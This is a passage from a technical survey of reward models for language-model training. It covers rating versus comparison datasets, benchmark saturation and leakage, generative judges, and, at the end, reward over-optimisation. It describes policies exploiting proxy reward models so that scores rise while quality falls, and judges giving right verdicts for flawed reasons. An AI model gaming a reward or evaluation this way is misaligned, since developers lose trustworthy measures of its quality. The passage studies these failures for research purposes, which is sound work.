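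Meta dropped the margin from its next model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says the margin improved results less once there was more data. This is plausible, because a large set of comparisons already contains much of the information that a margin adds. In the earlier example with 31 comparisons, A's lead over C was larger than its lead over B, even though nobody had recorded how strong each preference was. Meta also removed pairs with similar answers, which left fewer near-ties for a margin to separate from clear wins. For some prompts, raters edited the chosen answer to improve it, which produced three ranked answers. Lambert reports that none of the many modified losses has become standard.

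### Ratings on five qualities

A rater can give each answer a mark instead of comparing answers. NVIDIA took this approach in a series of public datasets that began with *HelpSteer* (2023). Raters scored every answer from 0 to 4 for each of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The reward model has the usual architecture, except that its last layer returns five numbers instead of one. The loss is the squared difference between each predicted rating and the raters' rating. If raters gave an answer 4 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.5, the loss is 1.5² = 2.25. The gradient for each prediction is proportional to its error and is zero when the prediction is right, so each score has a fixed target even when raters are unanimous. The scale from 0 to 4 also avoids the widely varying rewards that made squared error perform badly on the robot tasks of 2017.

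Ratings also give the scores a fixed zero. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that this makes scores comparable across prompts, which Bradley-Terry scores are not. A predicted helpfulness of 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt, so a developer selecting examples for supervised fine-tuning can discard everything below 3. With a Bradley-Terry model, the developer can only pick the best of several answers to the same prompt.

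Rating qualities separately lets developers decide afterwards how much each should count. To train policies, NVIDIA used a reward of 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, with no weight on complexity or verbosity. Wang and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity separately also helps keep the model from rewarding length as if it were quality. However, the five ratings contain overlapping information. In HelpSteer2, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness was 0.94.

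The main weakness of ratings is that people use scales differently. Suppose a strict rater would give answers A and B scores of 3 and 2, while a generous rater would give them 4 and 3. If the strict rater sees only A and the generous one sees only B, both answers get a 3 and the difference disappears. A comparison avoids this problem because both raters would choose A.

NVIDIA tried to limit this in HelpSteer2 by having each rater score both answers to a prompt, one after the other. At least three people rated each answer, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped prompts on which raters still differed by more than 2 points. Altogether it discarded about half of the ratings and kept 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

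Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Part of this rise is automatic, since removing the ratings that disagree most leaves ratings that agree more closely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also removes answers on which people's tastes really differ.

The cleaner data nevertheless produced much better reward models. Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model separately on several datasets and tested each version on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Training on HelpSteer2 gave 88.8%, compared with 66.1% for the original HelpSteer, which had one rater per answer. Anthropic's dataset, which has more than ten times as many comparisons as HelpSteer2, gave 73.9%. Better ratings may not explain the whole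 improvement, because HelpSteer2's answers also came from stronger and more varied models.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Testing whether ratings or comparisons train better reward models requires both kinds of data for the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides both. After rating the two answers to a HelpSteer2 prompt, each rater chose between them and marked the choice as slightly better, better or much better, with no option for a tie. The researchers removed pairs with large disagreements or an average preference near zero, which left 7,118 comparisons.

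The choices contained information that the ratings lacked. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

Wang and colleagues trained all the models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Besides the standard loss and Llama 2's margin loss, they tested a new one, the scaled Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

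Here m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. A comparison marked "much better" has the same effect as three copies of one marked "slightly better". Suppose eight raters call A much better than B, and two call B slightly better than A. The weights are 24 to 2, so A's lead settles at ln 12 = 2.48. If all ten mark the same strength, the lead settles at ln 4 = 1.39, whatever that strength is.

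| Training data and loss | RewardBench, from the language model | RewardBench, from the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, all five qualities | 92.4 | not tested |
| Ratings, helpfulness only | 93.0 | the starting point |
| Comparisons, standard | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Comparisons, margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Comparisons, scaled, then extrapolated | not tested | 94.1 |

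The best ratings model and the best comparisons model scored nearly the same, at 93.0 and 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the loss uses everything the raters recorded. They got their best result by combining the two formats. They first trained the model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continued training it on the comparisons with the scaled loss. Finally, they multiplied each parameter's change during the second stage by about 1.5, a technique called ExPO. The resulting model ranked first among more than 140 models on RewardBench in October 2024.

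Most of these differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 items, so at 92% accuracy the standard error is about half a point. The scaled loss's advantage over the other two is fairly convincing because it appeared from both starting points. The gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to be evidence of a real difference. The last 0.4 points came from choosing the best of nearly thirty extrapolation factors.

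Wang and colleagues used the reward model with REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm, to train the original Llama 3.1 model. The model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts with answers judged by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. PPO with the same reward model reached only 58.6, and DPO on the comparisons stayed near 53 with all three losses, so the choice of algorithm mattered far more here than the choice of loss. GPT-4 Turbo may also have favoured the REINFORCE policy's longer answers.

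### Specialist raters in HelpSteer3

For its next dataset, NVIDIA again recorded the strength of each preference and used the scaled loss, but it changed who compared the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of text in 13 languages other than English had to be fluent in the language they judged.

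Preference strength also varied with the firm that supplied the raters. Raters from the firm for English and code mostly marked one response "better" than the other, while raters from the firm for other languages mostly marked slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suspect that the firms trained their raters differently, though the prompts may also have been easier. Whatever the cause, the scaled loss would give more weight to comparisons from the first firm.

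RM-Bench and JudgeBench are two newer tests of reward models. RM-Bench inserts errors, sometimes a single wrong word, into good answers and varies the length and formatting of both versions. JudgeBench consists of correct and incorrect answers to hard questions. Reward models trained on parts of HelpSteer3 reached 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the best earlier results. A model trained from the same starting point on HelpSteer2's comparisons reached 77.3% and 68.6%, so about half of the improvement came from the new data.

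More data did not always help. Training on only the 8,063 non-English comparisons gave the best score on RM-Bench, while training on the full dataset gave 78.5%. The model trained on the English comparisons had learned to prefer longer answers. It preferred the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect one was longer. For the multilingual model, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

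When Wang and colleagues used the reward models to train policies, the English one did better than the multilingual one, despite its lower RM-Bench score. It raised a Llama 3.3 model's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual one raised it only to 69.8. They trained each policy on its own reward model's prompts, so the prompts may account for part of the gap.

### Labels from models, and a filter for 40 million pairs

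Specialists are expensive, and a strong language model can label many more pairs. GPT-4 supplied the judgements for *UltraFeedback* (2023), the best-known dataset of this kind. A reward model trained only on those judgements predicted human preferences more than 6 percentage points better, on average, than earlier open models. However, Wang and colleagues note in their account of HelpSteer3 that such a dataset inherits GPT-4's mistakes, including a tendency to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

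*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a system that used people to check a small part of the data and models to extend their judgements to the rest. Skywork AI gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources, many with labels from models. The first stage covered about one million pairs in eight rounds, each with the following steps:

1. For each pair, a language model writes notes on the type of task, how subjective and controversial the choice is, and what a good answer would need.
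2. People check and label a small set of pairs. They can consult search engines and language models, but they make the final decision themselves.
3. Developers train a reward model on the pairs labelled so far by language models, and test it on the human-labelled set.
4. A program looks for unlabelled pairs similar to the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. It fetches eight for every error and fewer for correct predictions, depending on confidence. A correct prediction at 70% brings in three.
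5. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts, and the system combines their verdicts.

The second stage used no further human labels. A program compared the labels of the remaining pairs with the predictions of the best reward model so far, and language models judged the pairs where label and prediction disagreed. Another check used a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. This left 26 million pairs.

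Skywork used them to train eight reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The best one averaged 85.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The starting model also mattered, since an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the same data reached 79.3%.

To separate the effects of data quantity and quality, the researchers tracked the scores of reward models trained on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced a reward model no better than one trained on the small initial dataset alone. With filtered pairs, whose labels were more reliable, the score rose steadily as the data grew. Training on about 290,000 of the processed pairs, 1.8% of the total, was enough to beat the previous best open model.

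Many of the discarded pairs seem to have had the wrong label. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs and adding the pairs back improved the results further. An experimental model trained on all 40 million pairs, with the discarded ones reversed, averaged 88.6%.

Another set of tests, limited to the first round, measured what people contributed. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples gained 0.9 points over using them without examples. The benefit of human work depended heavily on how people worked:

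| What the human raters had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| The language model's notes as well | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, with search and other tools | 3.2 |

These results suggest that checking facts and running code improves labels more than adding another opinion does. They do not show that people judge better than models in general, since the most successful raters had help from language models and unaided raters added little.

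### How RewardBench lost its value

*RewardBench* (2024) was the first common test for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the reward model gets the item right if it scores the better answer higher. The items cover ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, and the final score is the average over these four categories.

Within about a year, the best models exceeded 95%, which left little room to measure improvement. Some of the gains came from features of the test rather than better judgement. In the mathematics items, correct solutions put the final answer in a box and incorrect ones put it after a heading, so a model could learn to tell them apart by format.

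GPT-4 had also labelled some of the difficult chat items. In the 2024 comparison, NVIDIA's best model and a Skywork model scored within about 2 points of each other on the subsets that people had labelled. Skywork's model led by 11 to 19 points on the subsets that GPT-4 had labelled, probably because its training data included judgements by GPT-4.

Test prompts had also leaked into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier dataset because they overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

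Higher RewardBench scores also stopped predicting better performance elsewhere. *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares 31 open models and finds that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, results on newer tests did not consistently improve. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) finds that among the top models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with them.

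### What RewardBench 2 changed

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of them from real chatbot conversations that had not appeared in earlier tests. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two answers. This format alone makes the test harder, because a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would put the good answer first about 0.9³ = 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Models that did well on RewardBench typically scored about 20 points lower on the new version.

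The test covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A sixth category, Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the differences among the correct answers. Suppose a model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.5 and "brown" 1.0. The order is right, but training on these scores would mostly teach a policy to answer "red" instead of "green".

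The highest score in Malik and colleagues' comparison was 84.1%, from the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model. Skywork reports 86.5% for its experimental version with reversed pairs. Precise instructions were the hardest category even for these two models, both from 2025, which scored 66% and 68%.

Researchers still used the test in 2026, often together with others. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses it, and *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) uses five benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench. A high score on such tests does not mean a reward model can predict what a particular person wants. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests individual preferences, no model exceeded 76% in any subject area.

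Malik and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its usefulness in practice, and found that it does for best-of-N selection. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers, the correlation between their RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87.

For reinforcement learning, the benchmark was useful only for identifying poor reward models. Of the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, those scoring between 50% and 68% produced similarly good policies, unless the reward model and the policy had started from different models or the reward model's training prompts differed from the policy's. In both cases, results dropped sharply. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than download the top-scoring model.

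### When an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly

Meta's researchers assumed in 2023 that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it also matters how much the scores vary across the answers the policy writes. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy gradient update depends on how far each score is from the average.

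To show the effect, we add a fourth answer, D, which is gibberish, to the three from the earlier example. The policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.299 and 0.001, and their true order from best to worst is A, B, C, D. Both reward models below use the full range from 0 to 1, so the comparison does not depend on the overall scale.

| | Accurate reward model | Less accurate reward model |
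|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B, C, D | 1, 0.99, 0.98, 0 | 1, 0, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Pairs in the right order | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Variance of scores over the policy's answers | 0.001 | 0.144 |
| Change in A's logit in one step | +0.002 | +0.148 |

Nearly all of the first model's score range separates sensible answers from gibberish, which the policy almost never writes. The answers the policy does write get almost the same score, so the update is tiny. The second model wrongly ranks B last, but it clearly separates A from the others. Measured by the correct scores (2.48 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C), one step with the second model improves the policy's average answer about 34 times as much as one step with the first.

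Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The result applies to improvement in true quality as well as in the predicted score.

They tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an existing reward model in place of human judgement. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers similar scores. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 60% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. In the first passes through the data, some of these less accurate models worked better than training directly on the true reward. After one pass, the variance of a model's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with improvement in the true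 reward, and averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

A reward model trained entirely on pairs of the policy's own answers had twice the variance of one trained on other models' answers (0.63 against 0.31). It was more accurate on the policy's answers (66% against 59%) but less accurate on other models' answers (63% against 76%). A benchmark built from other models' answers would have ranked the two reward models in the wrong order for training this policy.

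High variance does not make up for poor accuracy. In a test with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised the predicted score the most, but the true reward did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between policies, because a reward model's scores can vary widely over one policy's answers and hardly at all over another's. Variance does not matter for best-of-N selection, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Accuracy also becomes more important in longer training runs, where the true reward levels off sooner under an inaccurate model and may then fall.

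## Reward models that write out their reasons

The reward models described so far are often called scalar because they return a single number, with no explanation. A generative reward model keeps the language model's usual output layer and writes its judgement as text. In the simplest version, a developer gives an ordinary chat model a prompt, two answers and instructions for judging them. Lambert reproduces an influential set of instructions that tells the model to write a short explanation, then a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a verdict written after an explanation can depend on errors identified in that explanation. A scalar reward model has to compute its score in one pass through the network.

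### How DeepSeek-GRM judges and how it learns

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek-GRM, a judge built for this purpose. It first writes principles, which are criteria suited to the prompt. For a medical question, these might be accuracy and a clear warning about when to see a doctor. It then critiques each answer against these principles, and finally scores each one from 1 to 10. The same format works for one answer, a pair or a longer list.

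DeepSeek trained the system in three steps:

1. A language model writes several judgements of each labelled comparison. The developers discard judgements whose scores contradict the label, along with comparisons so easy that every judgement was right. Supervised fine-tuning on the rest teaches the judge the format.
2. The judge writes new judgements of labelled comparisons. A program reads the scores and gives a reward of 1 if the preferred answer scored highest and −1 otherwise. GRPO, a policy gradient algorithm, then makes the rewarded judgements more probable.
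3. A second model, this one scalar, learns to predict whether a written judgement is correct, so that it can filter out bad ones later.

When the finished judge scores new answers, it writes several judgements and adds up the scores. Suppose three judgements give A scores of 7, 8 and 6, and give B scores of 7, 5 and 7. The answers tie in the first judgement, A scores higher in the second and B scores higher in the third, but A leads by 21 to 19 overall. Adding the scores also makes the scale finer, because three judgements can produce any total from 3 to 30. If the filter removes the third judgement as unreliable, A leads by 15 to 12.

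### One comparison under both kinds of training

In the second step, the judge is itself a policy that outputs judgements. It receives a reward when a judgement agrees with the label, whereas training a scalar reward model only penalises its prediction errors.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The rater preferred answer A, which lists an economic crisis, social inequality and Enlightenment ideas, to answer B, which mainly blames a weak king.

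Suppose a scalar model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.5, which gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. If the label prefers A, the Bradley-Terry loss acts directly on the two scores, pushing A's up and B's down with a strength of 0.38 (1 − 0.62).

Suppose a generative judge writes eight judgements of the same pair, and five correctly score A higher. With rewards of 1 and −1, the average is 0.25, so the five correct judgements have an advantage of 0.75 and the three wrong ones −1.25. GRPO divides these by the standard deviation of the rewards, 0.97, which gives 0.77 and −1.29. Training then makes every token of the five correct judgements more probable and every token of the other three less probable. The label doesn't indicate which sentences were sound or how far ahead A should be, so scores of 7 and 6 earn the same reward as scores of 9 and 2.

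If all eight judgements are wrong, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the judge learns nothing from the comparison. A scalar model, by contrast, gets its strongest training signal when it is confidently wrong.

The two kinds of training also treat disagreement between raters differently. If eight raters out of ten choose A, the Bradley-Terry loss trains the model to predict an 80% preference for A. Rewarding a generative judge for each verdict that matches a label involves no logarithm, so the judge earns the most by always picking A. Its verdicts then no longer show that two raters in ten disagreed.

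Generative judges can learn from an ordinary loss too. If the judge writes only "A" or "B", supervised fine-tuning can use the label as a fixed target and penalise low probability on it. Reasons are harder to teach this way, because preference datasets rarely contain any to copy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tried several ways of teaching a 4-billion-parameter judge of short stories to reason before its verdict. Without training, the judge matched 60.0% of the labels. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, while GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

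### Both kinds trained on the same legal comparisons

In *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative judge on the same roughly 39,000 pairs of answers to legal questions, mostly from judicial examinations. GPT-5.2 scored six answers to each question against a reference answer, and the best and worst became the chosen and rejected answers. The researchers trained the scalar judge with the Bradley-Terry loss and the generative judge with GRPO, using a reward for each correct verdict. They also trained versions on a subset of 6,000 pairs.

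They tested the judges on LegalRewardBench, a set of 1,331 pairs, mainly about Chinese law, with human-verified labels. The table shows the percentage of pairs judged correctly for two starting models.

| Judge | From Qwen3-8B | From Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.69 | 65.78 |
| Untrained, shown a reference answer | 82.26 | 71.11 |
| Scalar, 6,000 pairs | 68.44 | 73.03 |
| Scalar, 39,000 pairs | 72.95 | 72.58 |
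| Generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.15 | 63.82 |
| Generative, 39,000 pairs | 78.96 | 70.81 |

When both judges started from Qwen3-8B, the generative judge scored 6 points higher than the scalar one. Each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so this difference is probably real. When both started from Qwen2.5-7B, the scalar judge scored 1.8 points higher, which could be chance.

When trained on all the data, the scalar judges built from Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored almost the same, although Qwen3-8B had been ten points better before training. Scalar training replaces the output layer, and here it seems to have made little use of the model's existing ability to judge in words. Generative training builds on that ability, so Qwen3-8B stayed ahead.

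A scalar model can make up the difference with more data. Skywork's scalar model also started from Qwen3-8B but was trained on 26 million mostly general comparisons. It scored 78.14%, within a point of the generative judge trained on 39,000 legal comparisons.

Showing the untrained Qwen3-8B a reference answer helped more than either kind of training. Large general-purpose models did better still, with Claude Opus 4.7 reaching 86.85%, or 91.81% with reference answers. The leading judges on this test were all general-purpose language models, although according to Lambert's textbook, generative judges tend to trail standard reward models on benchmarks. Huang and colleagues suggest that the specialised reward models did worse because good legal preference data is scarce and general preferences transfer poorly to law.

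The results also predicted how well a judge did at best-of-N selection. Ten judges each picked the best of four answers to questions from two other legal benchmarks. Their ranking by the quality of the selected answers almost matched their ranking on LegalRewardBench, with a correlation of 0.98.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Raychev and colleagues studied what happens when a policy trains on a judge's verdicts for hundreds of steps, which selecting from four answers doesn't test. They used short stories, whose quality no program can check.

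The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of unseen pairs. The reference judge then relabelled about 21,800 pairs, which the researchers used to train smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained some to write only a verdict, using supervised fine-tuning, and others to reason before giving a verdict, using GRPO.

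The researchers then used each small judge to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The policy wrote two new stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO trained the policy on that choice. The reference judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

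For judges that wrote only a verdict, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a gain of about 136 Elo points in the policy's rating, compared with 176 for each doubling of the policy's own size. The gains continued when the judge was larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to average ratings of 1,467, 1,513 and 1,630 over each run's five best stages. The pattern was less regular for judges that reasoned first, with the 8-billion-parameter judge doing slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

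Reasoning made judges more accurate at every size, but usually less useful for training. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the judge that wrote only a verdict reached a higher peak rating. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons.

A single judge could also become more accurate but less useful as its training continued. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps and trained a policy with each version.

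| Judge's training steps | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.7% |
| 50 | 61.5% |
| 100 | 64.5% |
| 150 | 68.7% |
| 200 | 71.5% |
| 250 | 79.2% |
| 300 | 82.3% |

The judge from step 250 trained a better policy than the one from step 300, despite being 3 points less accurate. Accuracy still helped up to a point, since trained judges produced policies with higher peak performance than untrained judges did.

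Raychev and colleagues measured accuracy on human-written stories, whereas the policy learned from verdicts on its own stories, which changed during training. A judge's errors may also matter more on some pairs than on others, because pairs differ in how much they change the policy and in which direction. This resembles the earlier finding that a scalar model can rank answers well yet train a policy slowly, but Raychev and colleagues did not measure which errors caused the gap.

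The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less certain than the ratings suggest. The reference judge also wrote only verdicts and came from the same Qwen3 family, so it may share preferences with the small verdict-only judges. When a different Qwen model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those from policies trained by verdict-only judges in only 42 of 80 cases. Highly rated stories could also be repetitive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the higher-rated policy began with the same line.

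### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In the French Revolution example, the judge and the rater both chose answer A. The rater rejected B for historical inaccuracies, but the judge wrote that both answers were factually correct and that A was better organised. A reward for correct verdicts reinforces this judgement as much as it would a judgement that found the errors. On another prompt, a judge trained this way might prefer a well-organised but false answer.

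In mathematics, a faulty method rarely leads to the right number, but a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing. Wang and colleagues compared the reasons language models gave for their verdicts with comments from the human raters of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. The reasons were flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from RM-R1, a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. These rates may be somewhat too high, because a judge can have a good reason that the rater did not mention.

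To correct this, the researchers trained a judge with an extra reward for giving the rater's reasons. A wrong verdict earned 0 and a right one earned 1, plus a bonus if the judge's reasons matched the rater's comment. Another language model, GPT-5 mini, listed the main points in the judge's reasons and the rater's comment and measured their overlap with the F1 score, which combines the share of the rater's points that the judge made with the share of the judge's points that the rater had made.

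Suppose the rater made two points. A judgement that makes both of them and one other has an F1 score of 0.8, which is above the threshold of 0.5 and earns the bonus. If it makes both and four others, the score is exactly 0.5 and there is no bonus. This discourages a judge from listing every possible criticism to include the right ones. Wang and colleagues report that counting only the share of the rater's points that a judgement includes tended to cause this.

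The raters' comments made the reasons much easier to check. On 49 judgements that the researchers had labelled themselves, GPT-5 mini was right about whether the reasons were sound 49% of the time when asked directly. Comparing the main points with the rater's comment raised this to 86%.

Few datasets include such comments, so Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model to predict the full reward for a judgement, penalising its squared error on the examples with comments. The scalar model then supplied the bonus for comparisons that had only a label. They had to keep training it alongside the judge, because its accuracy declined as the judge's writing changed. Giving the bonus only where comments existed worked worse than giving no bonus, possibly because the judge was then rewarded for different things in the two parts of the data.

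With the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for one that learned only from verdicts. The paper prints the first average as 64.8%, but its seven individual results average 63.4%. The researchers also used each judge to train a policy, and four language models compared the two policies' answers. On average, the policy trained with the judge that received the bonus won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. That difference is larger than one would expect from the benchmark scores, but no people compared the answers.

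### Cost, answer order and the case for scalar models

Writing reasons takes time. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge that was rewarded only for its verdicts, each training step took 156 seconds, and the judge spent 95 of them writing. Rewarding its reasons as well increased the step to 196 seconds, even with some of the work running in parallel. The judge also has to write when it is used to train a policy. If each judgement has 500 tokens and the system combines eight of them, the judge writes 4,000 tokens for every comparison, whereas a scalar model only reads each answer once.

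Extra judgements from the same model may add little because they tend to share its biases. Raychev and colleagues found that a majority vote over 5 or 16 judgements improved accuracy only modestly, so they used one judgement for each order of the answers.

Judges that compare answers in pairs also have to run more times to rank a group. GRPO might sample eight answers to a prompt. A scalar model can score them in eight passes, but comparing every pair takes 28 judgements, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Wang and colleagues reduced the number with a double-elimination tournament, in which an answer drops out after two losses. For eight answers, this takes 14 or 15 comparisons.

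A judge that reads two answers together may also favour one because of its position. To counter this, Huang and colleagues tested each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Raychev and colleagues used both orders during policy training too, and dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. A scalar model avoids the problem because it scores each answer separately.

To train a judge to be consistent, Raychev and colleagues doubled the reward for correct judgements when most of the judge's verdicts were right in both orders. The bonus had almost no effect because GRPO compares each judgement only with others of the same pair in the same order, then divides by the standard deviation of their rewards. If five of eight judgements are correct, rewards of 1 and 0 give advantages of 0.77 and −1.29. Doubling the reward to 2 doubles both the differences and the standard deviation,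 so the advantages stay the same.

Scalar models can also be more accurate at small sizes. The best scalar model with 8 billion parameters averaged 68.7% on Wang and colleagues' seven benchmarks, about five points more than their 7-billion-parameter generative judge. Their 32-billion-parameter judge averaged 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of a scalar model with 70 billion parameters. These models had different starting points and training data, so the results do not isolate the effect of size. A scalar reward model is still a strong choice for a developer who has to score millions of answers with a small model.

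### Automatic checks and written rubrics

By 2026, learned preference scores were one of several sources of reward. The automatic checks for mathematics and code described earlier supply a reward without predicting what people would prefer.

Checking only the final answer, like checking only a judge's verdict, can reward faulty reasoning. Lambert describes two kinds of learned scorer for solutions to such problems. An outcome reward model predicts, at every token, whether the solution will end in a correct answer. Its training labels come only from the final result, so if a solution contains a mistake but ends correctly, all its tokens count as correct. A process reward model learns from a label for each step, typically 1 for correct, 0 for neutral and −1 for incorrect. This requires much more detailed labels, just as checking a judge's reasons requires raters' comments. Both models are usually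 trained with a cross-entropy loss on these labels, not on comparisons.

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer to a particular prompt should meet. A language model then grades answers against the rubric. People can inspect and correct the rubric, whereas a scalar model's standard is implicit in its parameters.

Huang and colleagues combined these approaches to build LegalRewardBench. Annotators with legal training wrote rubrics based on the reference answers. Fixed rules scored answers to tasks with a checkable result, such as predicting a prison sentence, and a language model applied the rubrics to the rest. People then checked each preference, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the human and automatic judgements agreed.

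The judges' self-written rubrics were less reliable. When Huang and colleagues prompted five language models to write a short rubric before comparing two answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 1.3 points, but Kimi K2.5's fell by 8.8 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 0.9. This is probably because the models listed general qualities such as clarity and completeness, whereas the annotators' rubrics named specific legal points an answer had to cover. DeepSeek-GRM's principles are also a kind of self-written rubric, but its training rewards principles that lead to correct verdicts, which prompting alone cannot do.

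## What happens when a model is trained too hard on the score

A policy trained long enough against a reward model usually keeps earning higher scores after its answers start to get worse, as happened with the Reddit summaries in 2020. This over-optimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Studying it with human raters is expensive, because they must judge answers from many stages of training to find where quality peaks, and neighbouring stages differ only slightly.

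In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human raters by using a large reward model instead.

### A reward model in the role of the raters

Gao and colleagues took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They call it the gold reward model. The experiment had three stages:

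1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to InstructGPT prompts, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as chosen. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which the researchers kept for testing.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons. They are called proxies.
3. The researchers optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against one proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N selection. The gold model scored the answers along the way, but its scores had no influence on the policy.

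The proxy's score kept rising with more optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, a small proxy rated "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a rambling sentence about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55. Scores for single prompts vary erratically like this, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts.

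### Where the peak falls

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N selection, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. They found that these formulas fitted the average gold score, counted from zero at the start:

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

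reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

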